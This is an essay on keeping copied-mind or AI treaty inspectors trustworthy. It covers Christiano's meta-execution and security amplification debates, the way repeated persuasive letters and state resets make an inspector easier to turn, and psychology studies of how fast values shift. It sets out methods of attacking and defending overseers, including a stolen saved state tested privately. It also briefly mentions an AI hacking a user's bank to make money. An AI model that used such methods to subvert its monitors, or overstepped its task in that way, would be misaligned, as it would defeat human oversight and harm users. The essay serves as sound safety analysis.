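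The amount of text an inspector can safely read is very small when counted in words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. If the operators allowed only sensible questions, they could permit somewhat longer ones, but nothing close to the length of a letter. The inspector reads two words in half a second, and an episode that short would be useless. Limiting how much the inspector reads, rather than how long the episode lasts, avoids this problem. An inspector who has read only two words of an attacker's text can safely spend an hour thinking about them, because the extra time gives the attacker no further influence.

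### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano proposed a procedure called meta-execution, which would let the inspector act on a letter without any copy reading all of it. Each copy sees a short message with pointers to other messages. It can follow a pointer, start another copy and question it, or reply to whoever asked. One copy of the inspector might see only "a letter of forty sentences from the ministry" and ask another whether the twelfth sentence makes a claim about the factory. The attacker writes the letter, but honest copies decide how to describe it to one another and try to avoid descriptions that would cause trouble, so an attack has to still work after they have described it in their own way.

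Christiano tried the idea on an imaginary agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy sees "not", another sees "playing", and each can answer questions about its word. Other copies combine the answers into a description of what the sentence means, such as "the assertion that someone lacks a certain property", with pointers in place of the details. The team can understand the sentence although no member has seen those three words together. In a harder version, the agent fails even if it merely thinks of the phrase. If the copies vary their wording at random, an outsider would find it difficult to force any particular unusual phrase on them. If the phrase still came up occasionally by accident, voting could overrule the few copies that failed. Christiano conceded that nothing would help an agent that failed at a phrase as common as "one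 more".

An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to break into parts, because it doesn't depend on particular words and somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano suggested judging it in steps. One copy decides whether a conclusion follows from its premises, without knowing what larger conclusion depends on the answer. Another reviews the list of steps and decides whether the whole chain should have persuaded anyone. Christiano counts an argument as unreasonable if a person who fully understood how it had persuaded them would think that it shouldn't have.

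The scholar's case for leaving some secret weapons unreported may contain a bad step, such as a claim that secrecy has always kept the peace. The copy that checked this step may have wrongly accepted it because it was persuasive. The team can divide that step further and check the parts. Or every step may look sound while the overall summary misleads, so another copy has to check the summary, and yet another has to review that check. An argument might pass at every level, however many levels the team added. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, it limits the whole method, because no number of rounds can make attacks harder to find than that argument.

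Christiano found it difficult to construct a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument that would pass at every level, and wondered whether such an argument should be called an attack. If an inspector examined the scholar's case in this way and still accepted it, the person in the saved state might well endorse the inspector's reasons. But the copies that examine each level all have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A blind spot about the reliability of distinguished scholars, for example, could affect the argument, the summary and every review of the summary.

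*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* had raised a similar difficulty. It describes someone in an impregnable fortress who gives up their own goals after a hostile AI sends them an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument. The person loses everything they wanted to protect even though the walls are intact. The essay asks how anyone could define a "subverted" mind without reference to its goals, and concludes that complete security is not very different from the problem of giving an AI good goals. No purely technical test can distinguish an attack on the inspector from legitimate learning, so its operators have to decide which changes it would be right to accept.

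Christiano's last case is an appeal to a broken intuition. Some questions take twenty seconds to ask, and people answer them immediately without being able to explain the answer or break it into parts. Most of these answers may be fine and a few badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture may make someone panic and answer irrationally. A time cap can't help much here because the question takes only twenty seconds to ask.

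Christiano's remedies all check the intuition against other evidence. Different copies can answer versions of the question with the details changed at random, which exposes reactions that depend on one particular wording. Another copy can read a description of the question and consider why an intuition about it might be unreliable. The team can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. If the inspector suddenly feels that it is extraordinarily important to burn a report, the others can learn that the question produces this feeling without having to burn the report. These remedies work less well when an intuition is wrong in all cases, rather than only in unusual ones, because every version of the question then gets the same wrong answer.

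### Can a safe team grow from safe pieces?

Christiano later added a note saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible. One commenter had pointed out that a team flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out almost any procedure, including one contained in the input. Division into pieces doesn't fix this, because each copy might do a small, innocent step while the team as a whole does what the sender wanted. Limiting what each copy reads could even make this harder to notice, since no copy would see enough to recognise the plan.

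Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. If a large group understands something that none of its members understand, the members' good intentions don't automatically carry over to the group. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the person inside can't make it order the food they like. Similarly, an honest inspector who compares two dates has no say in what the comparison is for.

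Christiano replied that the proposal doesn't rest on the claim that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He had also described two ways a team of well-behaved copies might go wrong. Ideas that spread easily could take over the team regardless of their merits, or a series of sensible-looking steps could add up to something nobody would have chosen. If one copy writes down what the user wants and another works out the best way to get it, the team may vigorously pursue a mistaken account of the user's wishes and leave no room for correction. The person who answers the questions would have to know enough to avoid dividing a task that way.

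Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, argued that dividing tasks also destroys some of the knowledge that makes people trustworthy. A good translator knows far more about both languages than they can put into words, and can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence. If twenty translators each see one word, the team loses that knowledge. Dai thought the same was true of helping someone. People who help well draw on a sense of what the other person means, what they would object to and when to check with them. They can't spell this out as rules or apply it to a fragment of the task.

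Dai's dilemma is that large pieces risk corrupting the person who reads them, while small pieces don't give that person the understanding needed to act well. A team working from small pieces would take requests too literally and miss ambiguity. In one of Dai's examples, someone asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into their bank because it hasn't understood that they would think this wrong. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn helpfulness safely.

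Christiano proposed to divide the tasks anyway and accept the loss. His plan would replace the original person with an "impoverished" one who can answer only the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, the team might know no French and have to use a dictionary or consult a human translator. Christiano regarded the bank example as a failure of competence, which a more capable team would avoid, and cared more that the team would not hide the theft to escape correction. He hoped that a small set of safe questions, used a huge number of times, could rebuild the competence lost by dividing the tasks. Nobody knew whether such a set existed, and Christiano called this a key question.

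Dai answered that outside experts have the same weakness as the original person. A human translator who reads the whole letter may be corrupted by it, and one who sees only fragments will translate it badly. Christiano accepted that consulting outsiders means trading off benefit against risk, and claimed only to have separated this problem from the problem of training the system.

Dai's objection is stronger for some of the inspector's duties than for others. An inspector can add up the deliveries of a chemical from fragments, and an attacker who controls one invoice gains little from it. But the inspector has to hear a whole conversation, and perhaps several, to tell that a factory manager is evading a question. Operators could split up the documents from governments under inspection and let copies read whole documents from people with no stake in the result. But those governments write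 most of what an inspector needs to understand, and an attacker could send a message through someone who seems disinterested.

Research that might have settled the question has slowed. Christiano hoped people could test meta-execution by acting as the copies, and he found some early experiments of this kind encouraging. A reader later searched the forum where much of the debate took place and found only one passing mention of meta-execution or security amplification in three years.

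### Identical targets and repeated tries

Resets make some attacks easier because each episode starts from the same state. A letter that persuades one AI inspector will probably persuade the next. A propagandist who wins over one human police officer still has to win over the rest of the force, who may respond differently. If the copies in Shulman's armies all responded alike, an argument that won over one would win over the whole army.

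An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose that each new letter has a 0.1% chance of turning the copy that reads it, independently of the letters before. After n letters, the chance that at least one has worked is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 63% after 1,000 letters and 99.3% after 5,000. If each one-hour episode includes one letter, 5,000 letters take 5,000 hours of the inspector's time, or about seven months. An inspector who runs a thousand times faster than a person would get through them in five hours.

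A person who remembered the earlier letters would grow suspicious. If every failed letter made the inspector 1% harder to turn, the chance that any letter ever worked would stay below 10%, however many the attacker sent. The reset removes this caution each time by erasing the inspector's memory of the letter, while the attacker still remembers every attempt.

Repeated pressure can also have the opposite effect and wear people down. An inspector who has refused the same request four hundred times may give in out of fatigue, whereas a fresh copy hasn't been worn down by the earlier requests. Resets therefore help against an attacker who relies on exhaustion, but they make things easier for one who keeps trying until an attempt happens to succeed.

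Operators can restore some caution by keeping the memory outside the copies: they can log every letter, limit how many each sender may submit, and begin each episode with a one-line warning about senders who have tried before. The warning takes almost no time to read, but it also brings the operators' suspicions into every episode and may make the inspector unfair to an honest government. Limiting submissions doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the saved state, because the attacker can then try letters on private copies and send only the one that works.

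A short episode also leaves no time to cool off. People who hear a persuasive argument for doing something drastic often sleep on it, and by morning they are calmer and can see the flaw. A copy with forty minutes left has to decide while the argument is fresh, or leave the decision to a successor that has never heard it. The reset removes the excitement, but it also removes the argument. To judge the argument, the successor has to read it, and then it may get just as excited.

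### Testing the saved state in advance

The advance tests that Shulman proposed for loyalty could also cover attacks. Operators can try a different letter on each fresh copy, and the saved state remains unchanged even after a million tests. A million attempts to corrupt an ordinary employee would change that person, who would also keep changing after starting the job.

If the operators allow only 10⁸ possible questions, they can test every one. At 30 subjective seconds per question, a single emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would need about five weeks. The operators could then look up the answers in a table instead of running the inspector again. If the same inspector could read freely for an hour, there would be more possible texts than anyone could ever test.

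Where the operators can't test every letter, they have to rely on samples. If 100 million randomly chosen letters all fail to turn the inspector, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million letters of that kind would succeed. That estimate applies only to letters chosen in the same random way, and an attacker does not choose at random. ARC, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls reasoning "mechanistic" only if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. By that standard, a long record of harmless letters is little evidence about the most dangerous one. For the same reason, Christiano preferred to ask how hard a bad input is to find rather than how common bad inputs are.

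If a test finds an attack, the operators can strengthen the inspector against it, for example by explaining the trick to it and saving the resulting state. Strictly speaking, they then have to repeat the earlier tests on this new state, because the explanation may have changed how the inspector reacts to something else.

The saved state also lets the operators test the letter's effect in a way that would be impossible with an ordinary person. They can start two hundred copies with the same factory accounts and show the ministry's letter to only half of them. If ninety of the copies that read the letter leave out a violation, and only two of the others do, the letter almost certainly made the difference. This test can detect an attack that no one understands, but it can't show whether the letter was right, because a letter that truthfully corrected an error in the accounts would produce the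 same pattern.

### Review by a fresh copy

A fresh copy that reviews a decision can undo the effects of an attack as well as a shock, if it can judge the decision without the argument that led to it. If the first copy dropped three violations from its report, the reviewer can find them in the accounts and restore them.

Nobody disputes the facts in the scholar's case. The first copy left the weapons out for reasons that take twenty pages to explain, and a reviewer who reads those reasons is as exposed to persuasion as the first copy was.

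The reviewer can instead read a description of what happened. If the reviewer learns that a copy abandoned a lifelong rule after receiving a letter from an interested party, that alone is a reason for doubt. Christiano made this point more precisely in an exchange with Dai about AI systems that protect people from manipulation. Suppose the operators know in advance that a letter will make any copy lenient. When a copy reads it and becomes lenient, the operators learn nothing about whether leniency is right. They can disregard the copy's new opinion without finding the flaw in the argument, provided they can predict the letter's effect as well as the attacker can. Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one, so a defender as capable as the attacker should be able to recognise it.

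Dai doubted that this would work in a conversation about what is right, where a sincere speaker and a manipulator may say much the same things. An honest argument also changes minds in a predictable direction. Christiano answered that a manipulator has to push the same way repeatedly, and that a capable defender would notice after a few instances that the errors all favoured one conclusion. A copy that lives for an hour may not see enough instances to notice this, so detecting the pattern would again depend on the operators' records.

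Dai also worried that if such filters treat every unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, they will block honest people with new ideas, and moral progress will depend on what the filters expect. The inspector's operators face a small version of this problem. They can instruct the reviewer to reject any departure from the saved state's rules unless the reasons fit into a few lines that it can safely read. That rule stops the twenty-page attack, but it would also stop a correct twenty-page argument.

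## How fast people's values change over years and after shocks

In the random-walk model, values took a century to drift to the danger line, but that figure was only an illustration. Psychologists have measured how fast values drift in real people by giving them the same questionnaire months or years apart. Sometimes a war or a terrorist attack happened between two rounds of a study, and in one case researchers gave the questionnaire again the next day.

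### Measuring values with a questionnaire

Most of this research uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts what people care about into ten broad values. *Brief Report* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013) defines security as the need for safety and stability in society, in relationships and in oneself. Power is the pursuit of status through control over people and resources. Benevolence is care for the people one often deals with, and universalism is care for everyone and for nature. The other six are achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, tradition and conformity.

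Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. The employee can't satisfy both conformity, by obeying, and self-direction, by refusing. Bardi and colleagues found that when one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle tend to rise slightly and its opposites tend to fall.

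The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 items, each with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". People rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. The adjusted ratings measure how much a person cares about each value compared with the others.

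The survey measures only priorities, and the treaty inspector's operators need to know more than that. An inspector could rate universalism highest for twenty years and still come to believe that the welfare of humanity sometimes requires filing a false report.

Researchers track both a group's average score and whether its members keep their places relative to one another. They call the second rank-order stability and express it as a correlation between two rounds of the survey. The correlation is 1 if the scores keep exactly the same pattern and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. If everyone in a town valued security one point more after a series of burglaries, the average would rise but the correlation would be 1. Operators need to know about both kinds of change because an inspector's values could shift along with everyone else's or independently.

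### What the long-term studies found

Bardi and colleagues followed four groups: 811 pupils in and around Germany for nine months, 129 British students for a year, another 119 for three months, and 135 Australian adults for two years. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). Leijen and colleagues (2022) used seven rounds of Dutch surveys between 2008 and 2020, the longest series covered here (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*). For very short intervals, Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average from earlier work (*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*).

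| Time between rounds | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.75 on average | Earlier work cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
| Three months to a year | 0.48 to 0.76, depending on the value | Pupils and students, Bardi and colleagues |
| One year | 0.53 on average | Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues |
| Two years | 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the value | Australian adults, Bardi and colleagues |
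| Three years | 0.53 on average | Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues |
| Four years | 0.69, then 0.77, on average | Young adults, Vecchione and colleagues |
| Twelve years | 0.44 on average | Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues |

The studies used different questionnaires and different kinds of people, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how fast values change. For example, the young adults' values look steadier over four years than the Dutch panel's over one. Within the Dutch panel, which used the same method throughout, the correlation was as high after three years as after one and only moderately lower after twelve.

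Other large studies also suggest slow change. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards. In Germany, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* tracked people from 1990, when they were 21 on average, until their forties. Correlations between successive rounds started at around 0.5, and for conservation they rose from 0.46 to 0.72.

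### How measurement error imitates change

Values probably change more slowly than one would infer from a correlation of 0.75 after six weeks. If the drop from a perfect correlation were all real change and continued at that rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.08 after one year and almost zero after twelve. In the Dutch panel, it was still 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

Most of the drop in correlation in the first weeks must therefore come from errors that don't build up, such as misreading a question, hesitating between a 5 and a 6, or hurrying through the last page. These errors lower the correlation about as much after a week as after a decade. Researchers who run only two rounds, close together, can easily mistake these errors for change.

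A rough calculation can separate the errors from the drift. Let ρ be the correlation that the questionnaire would give if no time passed between rounds, and let s be the correlation between people's real priorities one year apart. If real change continues at a steady rate, the correlation after t years is:

r(t) = ρ × sᵗ

The Dutch correlations of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve give a yearly stability of s = (0.44/0.53)^(1/11), or about 0.983, and a reliability ρ of about 0.54. On this estimate, people's real priorities correlate at 0.98 after one year and about 0.82 after twelve, so nearly all of the apparent change over one year was measurement error.

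The same estimate implies that, if the spread of scores in the population stays constant, a person typically moves √(2(1 − sᵗ)) standard deviations relative to others over t years, or about 0.18 after one year and 0.6 after twelve. If the movement is a random walk over shorter periods, it is about 0.01 standard deviations in a day and 0.002 in an hour. If 1,000 people were lined up by how much they value security, with the inspector in the middle, the inspector would typically move about 70 places in a year, four in a day and less than one in an hour.

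These figures exclude shifts shared by the whole population, which also took years and went in different directions. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, the Dutch panel came to value universalism more over the twelve years, while the New Zealanders came to value the welfare of others slightly less.

The calculation also counts real changes as error if they come and go within a year. Suppose the inspector wants revenge on a government for three weeks and then recovers. A yearly survey would probably miss those weeks. If it fell within them, the odd score would look like a mistake in filling in the form.

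### Age and eventful lives

Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults for eleven years and found that values kept changing into late adulthood, but changed more in younger people. Operators who want a mind with stable values might therefore choose to copy someone older.

Life events seem to matter more than age, however. Bardi and colleagues gave their Australian adults a list of life events, scored from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals had changed their values more over the two years, with a correlation of 0.25. For age, the correlation was only −0.15. Neither explains much, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. But the results suggest that some older people's values are steady because their lives have become uneventful, so those values might change if they took on eventful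 work such as inspecting secret weapons sites.

Tradition was the only individual value that changed reliably more in people with more eventful lives, and it changed in no consistent direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that severe misfortune leads some people to hold on more tightly to their faith and others to abandon it.

### Values after terrorism, lockdown and war

Values can also shift within a day. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared Finnish school pupils and university students, thousands of kilometres from New York, questioned before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The day after the attacks, pupils valued security more than a matched group questioned beforehand. In two later groups, security fell back towards its earlier level.

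Since the researchers questioned different people each time, they could not track how any one pupil changed and recovered. A higher score the next day may also mean only that security was on the pupils' minds. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of attempts to alter values deliberately, describes temporary change as what happens when an event brings a value to mind and a person who answers immediately rates it higher than usual. For the change to last, the person has to build a new way of seeing things and connect it with their other beliefs. A single event can start this, but gradual and repeated experience is more likely to.

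*Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) reports on 215 people who were surveyed nine months before the country's first lockdown, two weeks into it and four weeks into it. After two weeks, they cared more about several values, including personal security, caring for those close to them and following rules. By the fourth week, the increases for security and caring were no longer statistically significant, but people still cared more about following rules and thinking independently than they had before the lockdown.

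All of these shifts in values were small. The largest after two weeks was in independent thought, which had risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Negative feelings such as guilt and shame had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation. For a copy in its first hours after bad news, a change in mood may therefore be a greater risk than a change in values.

The largest shifts in this group of studies come from a very small study of 39 Israeli adolescents, about 13 years old, whose home region was under rocket fire during the war between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. Twelve days after the war began, they left for a summer camp in Detroit that had been planned before the war. Daniel and colleagues surveyed them four times, from the twelfth day of the war until six weeks after the ceasefire. They combined security, tradition and power into one score,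 on the theory that people turn to these values when they feel threatened. On a scale from −1 to 7, the boys' average rose from 3.41 to 4.05 and the girls' from 3.22 to 3.76.

Daniel and colleagues report these increases as 1.49 and 1.35 standard deviations, which is very large for values. But they used the standard deviation from the first round, and it had nearly doubled by the last. Pooling the two gives increases of about 1.05 for the boys and 0.9 for the girls. These are still large, but the study had no prewar survey or comparison group, so some of the change could come from the camp, the journey home or being 13.

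Most of the boys' increase also came surprisingly late. Their average rose by only 0.07 in the twelve days between the first two surveys, while the war was still going on, and about 70% of the total increase came between one week and six weeks after the ceasefire. Daniel and colleagues conclude that adolescents' values can develop rather quickly in wartime, and two months is quick compared with the Dutch panel. But it is slow compared with an hour-long episode, so a time cap would have stopped this change. The boys' values had not returned to their starting level by the last survey, although six weeks of peace is a short time to recover.

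In a later study, *Value changes during war*, Mizrahi, Roziner and Tartakovsky (2025) surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again eight months later. Achievement and the freedom to choose one's own actions had become less important to them, while dominance over others and the security of society had become more important. Among people who had felt more personally threatened, the importance of dominance rose more and concern for the welfare of all people fell more.

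That last pattern is worrying for an inspector whose job is to treat every government alike. But eight months passed before the second survey, so the changes could have happened on the day of the attack or built up over the following months. The war was still going on, so the study could not show whether people's values would return to normal in peacetime.

Some changes after September 11 seem to have lasted longer than the Finnish pupils' concern for security. In *Character strengths before and after September 11*, Peterson and Seligman (2003) compared answers to an online questionnaire from 4,817 people. Those who responded in the two months after the attacks scored higher on gratitude, hope, kindness, leadership, love, spirituality and teamwork than those who responded before. Scores were still elevated ten months after the attacks. However, respondents chose to take part, and the attacks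 may have changed which kinds of people did.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of events such as education, emigration, economic crises and war. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation. War and terrorism had the largest effect, an increase of 0.94 in conservation values, but this came from only three samples. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 for that figure. The paper prints 5.847, which would make the estimate meaningless, but this is apparently the test statistic copied into the wrong column.

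A more serious problem with the analysis is that all four groups of values show increases of about the same size, although conflicting values should move in opposite directions. Pop and David were looking for change in either direction, so they may have averaged the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. If so, random errors would inflate every average instead of cancelling out. Values also changed by 0.28 to 0.46 with the passage of time alone, about as much as with all the events together. The analysis is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical event changes anyone's values.

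Averages can understate change when a shock pushes people in different directions. *Widespread Religious and Spiritual Change Due to War* draws on answers from 1,278 Jewish Israeli students during the war that began in 2023. According to Religion News Service (2025), about one in four said they had become more religious and one in three more spiritual, while one in seven had turned away from religion. In an average, the students who turned away from religion would partly cancel out those who became more religious. Operators who knew only the average could badly underestimate how much a bombing might change their inspector's values, and they could not tell in which direction.

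### Sudden conversions

Some people describe a much greater change than any of these surveys recorded. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed people who said that a single brief experience had permanently transformed them, and called this "quantum change". If the accounts are accurate, a person's priorities can be rearranged in less than an hour and stay that way for decades.

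Accounts given years later are poor evidence of how fast someone's values changed. People's current values affect how they remember their former selves, so someone who has found a new purpose may recall the old life as emptier than it was. The moment they remember may also have been the end of a long process. A drinker who quits in one night may have been doubting, and half deciding, for ten years. If so, that night would not have had the same effect on a copy made from a state saved five years earlier.

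Interviews with people who say they changed for good also can't show how often such changes happen. People whose changes soon faded have little reason to volunteer, and the interviews can't show how many people had similar experiences but kept the same values. The Israeli students' answers have some of the same weaknesses, because the students judged for themselves how much the war had changed them.

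Sudden conversions could still happen without showing up in the surveys. If one person in a thousand changed completely, the group average and the correlation between survey rounds would barely change. An operator with a million copies of an inspector could not reasonably ignore events that rare, though an operator with only one inspector might.

### From ordinary lives to a copy at work

On the Dutch figures, values ordinarily drift so little in an hour that even a large error in the estimate would make little difference. If a copy's values typically moved fifty times as far in an hour as a person's do, they would still move only about a tenth of a standard deviation. At the ordinary rate, even a year-long episode would typically allow less than a fifth of a standard deviation. If slow drift were the only danger, operators could probably allow episodes much longer than an hour. They would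 then need many fewer handovers, where notes can rebuild drift.

However, nobody knows how many standard deviations separate an honest inspector from a dishonest one. The calculation also describes a typical person, but some people in the panel must have changed much faster. Operators would do better to measure the values of the person they intend to copy, several times over some years, before they make the saved state.

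The people in these studies also slept, saw friends and had lives outside work. An inspector who is becoming harsh may have a colleague who points it out, or a family who cheers them up at home. A copy that works alone for a subjective year has neither, and might drift much faster. It might also drift more slowly, since it would not go through marriages, bereavements or job changes. None of these studies followed people who spent years alone at a single task, so the measured rates are a better guide for an episode of an hour or a day than for one of several months.

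The studies of shocks show that how fast a value changes does not determine how long the change lasts. The Finnish pupils' concern for security rose within a day and soon subsided. The Israeli adolescents' values took weeks to shift and had not shifted back when the study ended. If the accounts of sudden conversions are right, those changes are both fast and lasting.

Psychologists have good reason to care most about how long a change lasts. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they found may have been fleeting, since they questioned people only twice. But operators of short episodes need to know how quickly a change can begin, because for them a passing change can do as much harm as a lasting one. The earliest measurement in these studies came the day after the event, so we can't tell from them whether the pupils' sense of security changed within a minute of hearing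 the news or over an evening of watching television.

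## Experiments that change people's minds in one sitting

Experiments can track a change of mind much more closely than surveys taken after attacks and wars. Researchers choose what people read or hear, time it to the minute, and compare the results with those of a group that read or heard something else.

These experiments may measure beliefs, attitudes or values. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a certain factory makes fertiliser. Milton Rokeach, the American psychologist who ran the best-known experiments on values, defined an attitude as a set of related beliefs about one object or situation, such as the ministry that owns the factory. He defined a value as a general standard, which can be a desirable state of the world, such as equality, or a desirable way to behave, such as honesty. A person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which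 shape many or all of those attitudes.

An attacker may need to change only a belief. An inspector who is convinced that a weapons plant makes fertiliser will leave it out of the report and still be honest. Operators therefore have reason to care about changes in beliefs, attitudes and values, but a change in a belief or an attitude is poor evidence that a value would change as easily.

### Confronting people with their own values

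Rokeach began the experiments at Michigan State University in 1966, using a method later called value self-confrontation. Students ranked 18 values by importance, including freedom, equality and happiness. They then saw a table of average rankings by 298 students at their university, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The accompanying text suggested that these students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

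Next, the students said whether they sympathised with civil rights demonstrators and saw a second table, in which students who had joined a demonstration ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth, while those with no sympathy for the demonstrators ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. They also read a question about whether opponents of civil rights cared a great deal about their own freedom but were indifferent to everyone else's. They spent a few minutes comparing their own rankings with the tables, and the session ended with some questions about how satisfied they were with those rankings.

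In the larger of two early studies, students who had seen the tables ranked equality 1.9 places higher three weeks later and 2.7 places higher after 15 to 17 months. A control group that never saw the tables ranked equality 0.7 and 0.3 places higher at those times. Sympathy for civil rights had not risen after three weeks, but it had after three to five months. A short episode would end before a change that takes months to spread from a value to an attitude could do so.

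Rokeach thought the method worked because people hold inconsistent values without noticing, and when someone points this out, they become dissatisfied with themselves and change. If he was right, the method should push people only towards values that improve their opinion of themselves. To corrupt an honest inspector this way, an attacker would first have to make honesty look selfish. The attacker might, for instance, send a letter suggesting that inspectors who report every small violation care more about a clean conscience than about the families who will go hungry under sanctions.

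In another experiment at Michigan State in 1970, the text discussed happiness instead of freedom, and students still ranked equality 2.3 places higher after six weeks, compared with 0.5 in the control group. When the text also discussed labour unions instead of civil rights, equality rose by only 0.6 places. Both versions pointed out an inconsistency, so inconsistency alone can't have caused the change. The accusation of selfishness may have caused it, since it hurts much more in an argument about civil rights than in one about unions.

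Some of the students may also have been conforming. Freedom moved up their rankings too, although the text implied that students already ranked it too high. Freedom was number one in the first table because it had the best average rank, but in the 1970 experiment that average was only about five. The table therefore made it seem to most students that their peers valued freedom much more than they did.

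Replication results have been mixed. At Louisiana State University, a close copy of the original procedure did not raise the importance people gave to equality significantly more than a control condition did, although one of three variants succeeded. The researchers also found no sign of conformity.

### Thirty minutes of television

Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method outside the classroom in 1979. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Experiment leaves no doubt about television's power to influence moral values*, the local stations of all three big networks in one part of Washington State showed the same half-hour programme at 7:30 one February evening. The actor Ed Asner told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third and equality twelfth, and asked whether this meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. The programme also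 promoted "a world of beauty", which the researchers linked to protecting the environment. Stations in Yakima, a similar area nearby, did not show it.

Interviewers telephoned 1,699 viewers immediately after a 30-minute programme. Over the following weeks, those viewers received letters asking for money for a black children's theatre group, a women's sports programme and an environmental campaign. The requests seemed unrelated to what they had watched. People who had watched without interruption gave more than people who had not. The researchers concluded that one such programme could affect large numbers of people for at least several weeks or months, and were worried enough to consider not publishing.

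Donations are stronger evidence than rankings, because a person can move equality up a list without spending any money. But viewers chose whether to keep watching, and people who watched half an hour about equality may already have been more willing to donate.

In *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube (1994) later reviewed the research on self-confrontation. Grube found support for long-term change in values, attitudes and behaviour, but concluded that nobody had yet established how the change came about. Grube was not an outside reviewer, having helped to run the television study.

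### Newer experiments on values

Much of the more recent work uses Schwartz's ten values, and very few of the studies test whether a change lasts. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* covers 25 experiments, of which only two measured values again weeks or months later. Bardi and Goodwin count any change in how a person rates or ranks a value as value change, even if it is temporary. By that definition, a few scenes from a film can change values. After watching parts of *Into the Wild*, in which a young man gives up his possessions to live in the wilderness, viewers rated universalism higher and conservation values lower.

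The most useful of these experiments for judging a time cap is a 30-minute exercise by Arieli and colleagues, which the review describes in detail. Participants read evidence that people are kinder than most of us suppose, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Their concern for others rose by about half a standard deviation. In a version that tested participants after four weeks, the increase was still about 0.4 standard deviations.

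For comparison, the Dutch survey figures imply that a typical person takes between five and six years of ordinary life to move that far relative to others. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of study define a standard deviation slightly differently, but even after a large correction, the change would still take years, compared with half an hour in the experiments.

Most of the experimenters were trying to make people more caring, so they had no reason to test how quickly someone could become callous. A few results suggest that values can also shift in that direction. Maio and colleagues showed participants made-up rankings in which their peers put one group of values first, and had them read and write about why those values mattered. Those values became more important to the participants, and the opposing values became less important. The effect held overall for all four groups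 of values they tested, including self-enhancement, the pursuit of personal success and dominance over others. This casts some doubt on the idea that self-confrontation can only move people in a flattering direction.

Values that everybody shares may be among the easiest to unsettle. Maio and Olson proposed that people treat such values as truisms and never work out why equality or helpfulness matters, because nobody around them disagrees. Asking people to list reasons for and against these values changed how important they thought the values were. An inspector who has been honest since childhood may likewise have no ready answer to a clever argument against honesty.

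Bernard and colleagues tested a remedy that works somewhat like a vaccine. People who wrote arguments about equality and then read an attack on it valued equality more than a control group did, by a little over half a standard deviation. Operators could similarly have the inspector work through the arguments for its own rules before they make the saved state. Every copy would then start with answers ready, though the exercise could also change the values it was meant to protect.

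### Conversations with an AI

Some of the best-measured changes in a single sitting are in beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, gave the evidence for it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three written exchanges, which took about eight minutes. Confidence fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. About a quarter of participants no longer thought the theory more likely true than false.

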